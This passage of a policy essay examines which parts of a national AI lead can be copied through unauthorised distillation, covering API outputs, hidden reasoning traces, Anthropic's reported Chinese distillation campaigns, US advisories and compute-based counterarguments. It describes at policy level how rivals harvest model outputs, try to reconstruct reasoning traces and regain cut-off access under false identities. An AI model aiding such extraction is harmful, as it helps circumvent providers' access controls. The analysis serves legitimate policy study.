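# Which parts of a national AI lead can be copied through model outputs, and which cannot

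## The parts of a national AI lead and what a model's answers can carry

A country has a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when its firms and public bodies build better AI systems than their counterparts abroad, or get more use out of them. Such a lead depends on models, the knowledge of how to train them, chips, researchers, data, and an economy able to use the technology. Models are harder to guard than chips, which are kept in data centres, or researchers, who have employment contracts, because the leading US developers sell access to their models to a very large number of customers. Anyone who can query a model can save its answers and train another model on them, which engineers call distillation. The model that supplies the answers, reasoning or grades is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

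Distillation is a routine technique. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) notes that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics distil commercial models for research, mostly without objection. Developers do object when a competitor distils their models in breach of their terms or access rules, as the three leading US developers said in early 2026 that Chinese firms had done. Toner calls this "adversarial distillation" and some companies call it a "distillation attack", but "unauthorised distillation" is a plainer name. How much a rival can gain from it depends on what the lead consists of and how much of that a model's answers can convey.

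### From three inputs to six parts

Policy writers in Washington have for some years divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which Ben Buchanan wrote in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these the "AI triad" and sums up modern AI in one sentence: machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Buchanan took the division from computer scientists to help policymakers see which tools they had.

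Toner, who now heads the same centre, used the triad in her Senate testimony of April 2026, with "hardware" in place of computing power and the finished model as a fourth item. She was sorting trade secrets for a hearing on Chinese theft of US innovation, so her list contains things that could be stolen. Of these, distillation mainly concerns data. She told the senators that distillation can let a rival speed up or skip some phases of its own development, but not take a model wholesale.

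A national AI lead includes a good deal besides trade secrets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress, defines competitiveness as how well a nation develops or deploys AI compared with other nations. Development means creating and refining AI systems, and deployment means adopting them for practical use. The framework groups fifteen factors under four pillars (science and technology, human capital, governance, economy), ranging from chips and data to education, tax policy and the cost of a work visa. GAO also asked 57 experts which factors matter most. For development, they put research far ahead, followed by data. For deployment, their votes were spread fairly evenly over the top five factors, which suggests that no single factor is known to make a country good at using AI. GAO adds that nations concentrating on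 development may miss the long-term benefits of deployment, and that a country with few old computer systems to replace may deploy AI faster than a richer one.

Fifteen factors are too many to follow through one question about copying, and three are too few. Six will do.

Model capability is what a country's best models can do. The capability gap is the distance between two countries' best models, measured in benchmark points or months.

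Training know-how is private knowledge of how to build and train models, including designs, recipes, failed experiments and practical judgement. Toner calls this knowledge "algorithmic secrets" and notes that one secret may be as short as a sentence in an internal message. Other know-how is tacit. People learn it by doing and by working with others, and they can hardly write it down.

The compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips that a country's firms and government can use. Talent means the researchers and engineers. It overlaps with know-how, since researchers who change employers take the recipes they know with them. But a country still has a recipe after it leaks abroad, while it loses a researcher who emigrates, so GAO treats the contest for researchers as one where one nation's gain is another's loss.

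Data covers everything a developer trains on. For a frontier model, Toner lists text collections of several trillion words, examples people wrote carefully for important uses, ratings that compare one AI answer with another, and text produced by other AI models.

The last part, adoption capacity, is a country's ability to spread a technology through its firms and public bodies and use it productively. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls this "diffusion capacity". It corresponds roughly to deployment in GAO's scheme and has no counterpart in the triad. Governance is a pillar in GAO's scheme but is not one of the six parts here, because laws mostly act through those parts. For example, visa rules change the supply of talent, privacy rules change the supply of data, and trade rules change the supply of chips.

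### How developers make a model

A language model is physically a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and build on it. Toner estimates that the file for one of today's leading models is several terabytes. Developers produce the weights in two stages.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Buchanan's example was GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes, and ran powerful computers for days to adjust the model's 175 billion weights so that it would imitate the text. The trained model could continue a news report or a poem.

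Post-training turns such a predictor into a useful assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Part of it is more imitation, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers. The rest is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 newsletter essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that the example set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions of words used in pre-training. A set of that size is small enough to build by buying answers from another company's model, and distillation is mostly used for this part of training.

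### Distillation in 2015 and distillation now

The word originally had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to squeeze what a large and slow model had learned into a small one that Google could afford to run for many users. Their models were classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits ends with ten scores, and a formula, the softmax, turns each score $z_i$ into a probability $q_i$:

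$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which gives very unlikely classes a noticeable share of the probability. In distillation, the teacher labels each training input with its whole distribution at a high temperature, and the student learns to reproduce these "soft targets" at the same temperature. If correct labels are available, the student also trains on them, usually with less weight. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

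The useful information is in the probabilities the teacher model gives to wrong answers. A good image model gives a picture of a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance of a carrot. One handwritten 2 may look slightly like a 3, and another slightly like a 7. An ordinary label is "2" in both cases, while the teacher's full distribution records the resemblance, and with it a good part of how the teacher generalises to new examples.

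Hinton and colleagues tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single number in it, a bias that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. In speech recognition, one distilled model kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy that came from averaging ten models.

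These are small classifiers from an earlier era of AI, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a student keeps of a modern language model. They do show how much information a full set of probabilities contains. A teacher's owner has that set but a paying customer does not, so Interconnects argues that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through the services on which US developers sell their models. People now use "distillation" to mean collecting the stronger model's text and training a student to predict it, which is better described as making synthetic data.

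The difference is easy to write down. Let $x$ be a question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the teacher's answer. A student that trains on the text minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, given everything before it. A student that trains in the manner of 2015 minimises

$$-\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

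where the inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, tens of thousands or more, each weighted by the teacher's own probability $p_T$. Text gives the student one token per position, and the rest of the distribution is gone. A customer who puts the same question a thousand times can recover some of it, at about a thousand times the price.

### What an API returns

Customers' software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends a query over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and send back a reply. The model's weights never leave those computers.

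OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists what such a reply contains: the text of the answer or refusal, any tool calls (the name of a function for the customer's software to run, with its inputs), web links if the model has searched, the reason the model stopped, the model's name and a count of tokens. For some models, customers can also request probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Even this access is shrinking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove all requests for probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off.

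The reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, is the most contested omission. As the programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026, it is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad. Users can read it in an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download and run. US developers used to show users more of it than they do now. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an older version of the company's documentation, records that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning while the later Claude 4 models returned summaries. The current page, Anthropic's *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Recent models send nothing readable by default, though a customer can opt in to a summary written by a separate model. In either case, the customer also receives an encrypted copy of the full trace that only Anthropic's servers can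 decrypt. Several of the newest models may also refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer.

Fear of imitation is part of the motive for hiding a model's reasoning. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to be trained on work it had paid for.

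A model's reply contains text, tool calls and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. It does not include the model's weights, training data or training method, all or nearly all of the token probabilities, or, usually, the full reasoning trace.

### One question, from query to training example

In a small programming task from OpenAI's customer guide *Reasoning models*, the customer asks for a bash script (a short command-line program) that takes a matrix in the form `[1,2],[3,4],[5,6]` and prints its transpose, with rows and columns swapped. The correct output is `[1,3,5],[2,4,6]`.

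Suppose the customer is a rival developer whose software sends the question. The teacher works through the problem out of sight, perhaps trying one way to split the string and then another, before writing the script. In a sample bill from the same guide, a model produced 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. OpenAI charges for all of them, but the customer can read only the other 162, plus a summary of the reasoning if it asked for one.

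The rival then runs the script on this matrix and a few others, including awkward ones with a single row or negative numbers. If the output is right, it stores the question and script as a training example; otherwise, it discards the script. During training, the student predicts the script token by token from the question, and each poor prediction leads to a small change in its weights that makes the teacher's script more likely. One example has almost no effect, but after training on a great many examples from varied tasks, the student should begin to write working scripts for questions that weren't in any data set.

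The rival can also show the teacher two scripts that the student wrote, ask which is better, and use the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. For longer jobs, it can save the teacher's whole sequence of tool calls, including which file it opened, what it changed, and which test it ran next. Training on these outputs does not automatically improve the student. Interconnects reports many cases in which answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and treats choosing and mixing such data as a research problem.

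The student receives the working script but not the 1,024 hidden tokens, which include the failed attempts that came before it. The pair also contains nothing about how OpenAI trained its model to write scripts.

### Four ways to affect a part of the lead

The example also shows that the phrase "copying a lead" is too coarse. A rival can affect a part of the lead in three ways by querying a model, and through a fourth set of routes that don't involve queries.

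Some of the lead can be copied through a model's outputs. For example, a student model can learn to write correct scripts from examples of them.

Outputs can also reduce a rival's need for something the provider has. A developer that would have paid programmers to write and check ten thousand solutions can buy them from an API. The rival doesn't get the provider's own collection of solutions, but it has less need for one. Outputs can substitute for chips in a similar way. Producing synthetic data takes computing power, and Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone who has money and too few chips. The provider keeps the chips, and the rival loses access to their computing power when the provider closes its account.

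Copying may weaken a part of the lead without transferring it. If a cheap student model draws customers away from its teacher, the teacher's developer loses revenue that would have bought chips and paid researchers, even though the rival has learned nothing about either.

Finally, some parts of a lead can't be copied through model outputs and spread only through hiring, publication, theft or smuggling. Google's researchers shared know-how openly when they published the 2015 paper on distillation. Toner lists cases of theft in her testimony. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted a man who had taken confidential files while working at Google, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to leading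 US developers. Toner also warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone, since Chinese engineers are inventive in their own right. So when a rival's model improves, several of these routes may have contributed along with the rival's own work, and the improvement alone does not show how much each contributed.

The six parts call for different questions.

| Part of the lead | Question to ask |
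|---|---|
| Model capability | How much of a teacher's ability does a student keep, and on which tasks? |
| Training know-how | Can a developer work out from a model's answers how to train such a model? |
| Compute stock | Does buying answers let a rival manage with fewer chips, and at which stages of training? |
| Talent | Does a strong teacher reduce the need for experienced researchers, or does it take such researchers to profit from one? |
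| Data | Which training data can answers stand in for, and which must a rival still gather? |
| Adoption capacity | Does a copied model help a country's firms and public bodies put AI to productive use? |

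## The view that frontier capability is the lead and distillation is draining it

Of the six parts, model capability gets most of the attention in Washington. Many US officials, and the companies that build the leading models, treat it as the lead itself. They believe that the country with the best models gains an advantage in war, the economy and world markets, and that chips, researchers and data matter because they produce such models. Capability is also the part that can be copied most directly through model outputs, so people who hold this view regard unauthorised distillation as a threat to national security.

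The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China. Two think tanks have since added to the case. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains how copying could help a rival. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) as a companion to another of its reports, collects the figures.

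### Why Anthropic puts intelligence first

Anthropic divides the competition between the US and China into four fronts. Intelligence concerns which country develops the most capable models, and domestic adoption concerns how well a country works AI into its businesses and public bodies. Global distribution concerns whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on, and resilience concerns whether a country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

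Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects new model capabilities to cause the largest shifts of power between states, and because it thinks capable models attract users and so drive adoption and distribution too. Its main example is software security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure. A government can put such a capability to use in weeks, and stronger models also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

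Public evidence that the Chinese military already uses distilled models is more modest. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reviews dozens of Chinese papers. In one, researchers from a People's Liberation Army unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code almost as well as it does. In another, engineers at a state-owned electronics group distilled large models so that street cameras could recognise faces in poor light. Most of the public-security work used Chinese models as teachers. Because publication is slow, the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung treats them as a minimum estimate of such work. They are good evidence that military researchers want distilled models, but tasks such as summarising code do not require the world's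 best model.

Anthropic concedes that China could gain advantages that outweigh its deficit in intelligence if it put slightly weaker models to work faster and sold cheap AI systems to the rest of the world. The paper's two scenarios for 2028 show the conditions under which that might happen. In the first, US policymakers have tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up adoption. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has no models comparable to the new US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers have done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government and firms adopt them quickly, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with models that are cheap and good enough.

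Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America" in the second scenario. In the detailed version of that scenario, they stay slightly behind, and China gains ground through adoption. Which front matters most therefore seems to depend on the size of the capability gap. Fast adoption can hardly make up for models that are two years behind, but it might make up for a three-month gap. Distillation matters to Anthropic's argument because it could keep the gap small enough for adoption to decide the outcome.

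### Four uses of a stronger model's outputs

CNAS describes four ways in which a developer can use another company's model during training.

The most familiar way to distill a model is to have it write synthetic training examples. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

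A developer can also collect reasoning traces, which teach a student model how to reach an answer. US developers hide most of these traces, though CNAS believes their defences still let some through.

In the other two uses, the student benefits from the teacher's judgement and doesn't need to imitate the teacher's text, or even see it. In data cleaning, the stronger model goes through a training set and removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning. In grading, which CNAS calls reward modelling, it judges the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Checking simple arithmetic doesn't require an expensive model. But if the student has rewritten a large program in another programming language, only a very capable grader can tell whether every feature still works, and a developer without one can't easily train a model on such tasks.

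### How the gains might compound and spread

Imitation also makes later training more productive. Since reinforcement learning rewards only successful attempts, a model learns little from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is under 2% when $p$ is 0.001 and 56% when $p$ is 0.05. A student model that has already imitated good solutions starts with a higher $p$ on many hard problems, so it gets more successes to learn from. Its developer can then add the improved model's own solutions to the pre-training data of the next model, which starts out more capable as a result. CNAS calls this cycle a flywheel and argues that answers from US models let Chinese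 developers make larger gains in each round.

US developers run the same cycle at the frontier. Distillation speeds up a follower's progress only while someone ahead of it is supplying better answers. According to Reuters, the Shanghai researchers made a similar point about their own method, saying that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

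The gains can also spread from one company to others in the same country. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on American answers, other Chinese developers can freely distil that model. If its weights are open, they can run it themselves and read its full token probabilities and reasoning as well as its answers. These outputs will lack whatever the model failed to learn from the American one. The American provider can close the first company's accounts, but it can't stop other companies from distilling the first company's model. This channel may be narrowing, since Anthropic observes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed.

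The last step concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic and CNAS expect models to help build their successors faster, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has said that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If progress is about to accelerate, a rival a few months behind is much more dangerous than one two years behind, because its own progress may accelerate at nearly the same time. A rival can also use American models as research assistants, which Anthropic lists as one way Chinese firms keep up.

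This is the weakest step in the argument that a rival could overtake the US. Training on a teacher model's answers mostly moves a student model towards the teacher, so to get ahead a rival must rely on its own research or combine good teachers with work of its own. Anthropic also argues that automated research favours whoever has the most computing power, since more chips allow more experiments. By that reasoning, automated research should widen the US lead. Distillation may put a rival in a position to compete in automated research, but the rival would still need the chips.

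### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

Most published numbers on unauthorised distillation come from one provider, Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to a news report carried by the stock-exchange company Euronext, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. That works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day.

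| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Date | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | disclosed 23 February 2026 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | disclosed 23 February 2026 | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | disclosed 23 February 2026 | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 288 to 720 billion |

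The companies apparently targeted different capabilities. According to VentureBeat's report of Anthropic's account, MiniMax targeted coding, tool use and agent coordination, and Moonshot tried at a later stage to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Alibaba operators targeted software engineering and long tasks.

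SCSP warns that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that the reporting periods differ. Anthropic can count requests accurately, but outsiders can't check its conclusions about who sent them and why. Anthropic has disclosed some of its evidence. VentureBeat reported that, in Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when the technology news site TechInformed covered the February disclosure, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter.

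The last column of the table uses Nathan Lambert's method, which multiplies the number of exchanges by an assumed average length. According to CNAS, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS applies the same method to a separate Google disclosure of 100,000 prompts and gets 1 to 2.5 billion tokens, which implies an assumed length of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At those lengths, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens, close to Lambert's range.

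That is very long for a question and an answer. The matrix script in OpenAI's customer guide came with 162 readable tokens, and 16 million exchanges of that size would total less than 3 billion tokens. But an agent that edits a large program may read and write whole files, and MiniMax, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the exchanges, mainly wanted that kind of work. So the estimate is reasonable for coding agents. If the average includes files that the customer sent in, though, a good part of the total is not Claude's writing.

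CNAS compares Lambert's total with the example set behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the total would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies also did not take equal shares. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. The volumes that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and Alibaba are large by any standard of post-training data, but CNAS's comparison doesn't work for DeepSeek.

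### The US government's case

The White House took up the argument on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum to the heads of federal departments. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as Asia Times quoted it. He conceded that copiers fail to reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he was concerned that they can offer what look like comparable models at a fraction of the cost, perhaps without the safeguards. The administration promised in the memorandum to share intelligence with US companies, but it imposed no sanctions.

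The accusations became more specific in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, and write that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say that it significantly shortens their timelines and lowers their costs. They also dismiss the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training its V3 model, because that figure leaves out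 the value of the distilled data.

The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original R1, the model that did most to make it famous, in January 2025, so the list as printed can't be right for that model. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

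### How much of China's progress the campaigns explain

The three agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that these are skilled companies in a cutthroat market, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to spend so much effort on something that wasn't worthwhile. CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped, so its developers must be getting such data elsewhere. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

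Heavy buying is evidence that the answers were worth their price to the buyers, but not that they account for most of the buyers' progress. Saving a few months of work or the wages of expert writers could have been enough to justify the price.

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung, who does not defend the practice, considers its role important but "not decisive".

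DeepSeek does not fit this view easily. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet is among China's strongest developers. One reply is that Anthropic sees only its own traffic. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. This account supports the view that DeepSeek distilled more than Anthropic could see, but it does not show how much DeepSeek gained.

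Benchmark scores don't show whether distillation is reducing the US lead either. SCSP reads the gap off a chart of Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and was back at about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Much of the narrowing came before late 2024, when the period described by the US agencies begins, and the gap grew for most of 2025 while the alleged campaigns went on. It might have grown more without distillation. SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate copying from Chinese engineers' own progress.

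A clean test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments on much smaller models have measured gains from distillation.

### Commercial interests and double standards

The companies that complain about distillation would profit from rules against it. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, linked Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to whether Anthropic could defend its technical lead ahead of a share listing. Sokhansanj objects that AI developers built their models on published research, open-source software and the public's writing, and now want to stop others from learning from those models. Broad restrictions could also shut out legitimate open-weight competitors.

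Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its figures, but its incentives are mixed. A company about to sell shares gains from government protection but is unlikely to benefit from telling investors that rivals can copy its product cheaply. Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. The documents Reuters reviewed describe Chinese researchers and firms training models on American outputs, mostly in small projects. Cheung cites a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Such answers suggest distillation, although a model can also pick them up from chatbot conversations posted online.

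Chinese officials reject the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry responded to the September advisory by calling distillation a neutral and common technique. The ministry said US firms have themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened countermeasures.

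The Americans agree that distillation is a normal technique, but they object to its use without permission. Chinese developers who publish a model's weights invite others to use it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so the ministry's example doesn't answer the charge. The accusation of a double standard has more force when it concerns American rivals. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for firms under its control, which excludes the same conduct by an American competitor.

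### Whether distillation is theft

Anthropic calls the distillation campaigns industrial espionage, and in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because a distiller never obtains the weights or the code, and US law gives the developer no clear ownership of what the distiller does obtain.

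Copyright protects a developer's software, which distillation can't copy, but it protects a model's answers only if a human contributed enough to count as an author. Patents offer little help because training on answers does not by itself use a patented method. A trade secret must be secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against a competitor that had collected insurance quotes in bulk. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

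Sokhansanj finds a stronger claim in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act, but using a false identity to return after the provider has cut off access might be. On this account, the company did wrong in how it gained access, and what it learned from the model's answers is not stolen property.

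The trade-secret argument could still change. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if someone had obtained full private reasoning traces, but wrote in July that there was no evidence anyone had. By then Anthropic had accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct such traces, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics. These attempts may have failed, so much depends on what the companies actually got. Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests some doubt about the present law.

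Han Shuo, a Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites, agrees with Sokhansanj that copyright protects how something is expressed, not the capabilities that distillation takes from a model. Han concludes that China should let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, whether or not the owners consent.

The legal question matters for remedies, but a rival learns as much from answers it buys lawfully as from answers it gets by lying. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before Congress passes stronger measures. Anthropic wants action now on access to models. It also asks for tighter controls on chips, partly because a company needs a minimum amount of computing power to make good use of the answers it collects.

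## The view that computing power is the lead and cannot be copied through answers

Other analysts think the chips are the lead. Any number of companies can use a good answer or a training recipe at the same time, but a chip can only be in one place, and querying a model doesn't give a rival more chips. On this view, distillation might give a rival models close to America's best without reducing the larger American advantage in chips.

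### Heim's production lines

Lennart Heim, who specializes in computing power and AI policy, argued for this view in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary published three months after DeepSeek released R1. He forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and urged US policymakers not to overreact when they did, because the US would still own far more AI chips, and better ones.

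Heim compares AI chips to a manufacturer's production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product, but each unit costs more to make, and the company has no spare lines for trying new designs. Similarly, China can train a competitive model if it gives enough of its chips to one project. Even US companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models. But China lacks the capacity to sustain many leading companies, run many experiments at once, and supply AI to its whole economy and to customers abroad.

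Heim also compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that the number an economy can employ depends on its chips. He says the US has roughly ten times China's computing power, and therefore ten times as many AI workers in fields from drug discovery to AI research. But his own chart shows a ratio of 6.4 to 1, with 77% of compute capacity in the US and 12% in China.

### Why a fivefold advantage might buy only a few months

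The forecasting group AI Futures Project drew a different conclusion from similar numbers. Its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never catches up, even though it steals American algorithms and finished models.

The group estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. Despite this fivefold advantage, the American lead can still be only a few months, because the best model comes from the single project with the most computing power, and American chips are divided among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's total, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips, 10% of the world's total, in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The two projects are therefore much closer in size than the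 two countries' chip stocks.

The group does not think Chinese talent can make up the difference, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI progress, a research workforce a thousand times larger, all as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. That result depends on the group's assumptions about how long researchers wait for chips to test their ideas, so it illustrates the argument more than it confirms it.

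Heim thinks the advantage in computing power would matter even if the two countries' models were equal, while the AI Futures Project thinks that advantage will keep the models unequal. Distillation is mainly a problem for the AI Futures Project's claim, because it might let a company with few chips keep its models level with the leader's.

### What became of the parity forecast

The US kept its lead on broad measures in 2025. On the benchmark index that SCSP used, the lead grew for most of that year, although Heim had expected parity.

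Estimates of the gap in 2026 differ. Graylin's essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts it at two to three months. In May, Anthropic put it at several months or more. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity and put it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

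GLM-5.3 also shows how such estimates can vary with the test used. According to Z.ai figures reported by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Release dates can also understate the gap. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, but about seven months after Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January.

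Heim was too optimistic about Chinese models, but his main argument does not depend on that forecast. He claimed that the American advantage would survive parity, which nobody can test unless Chinese models reach it. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month lag has been more accurate, and is in the middle of the 2026 estimates.

### How much computing power each country has

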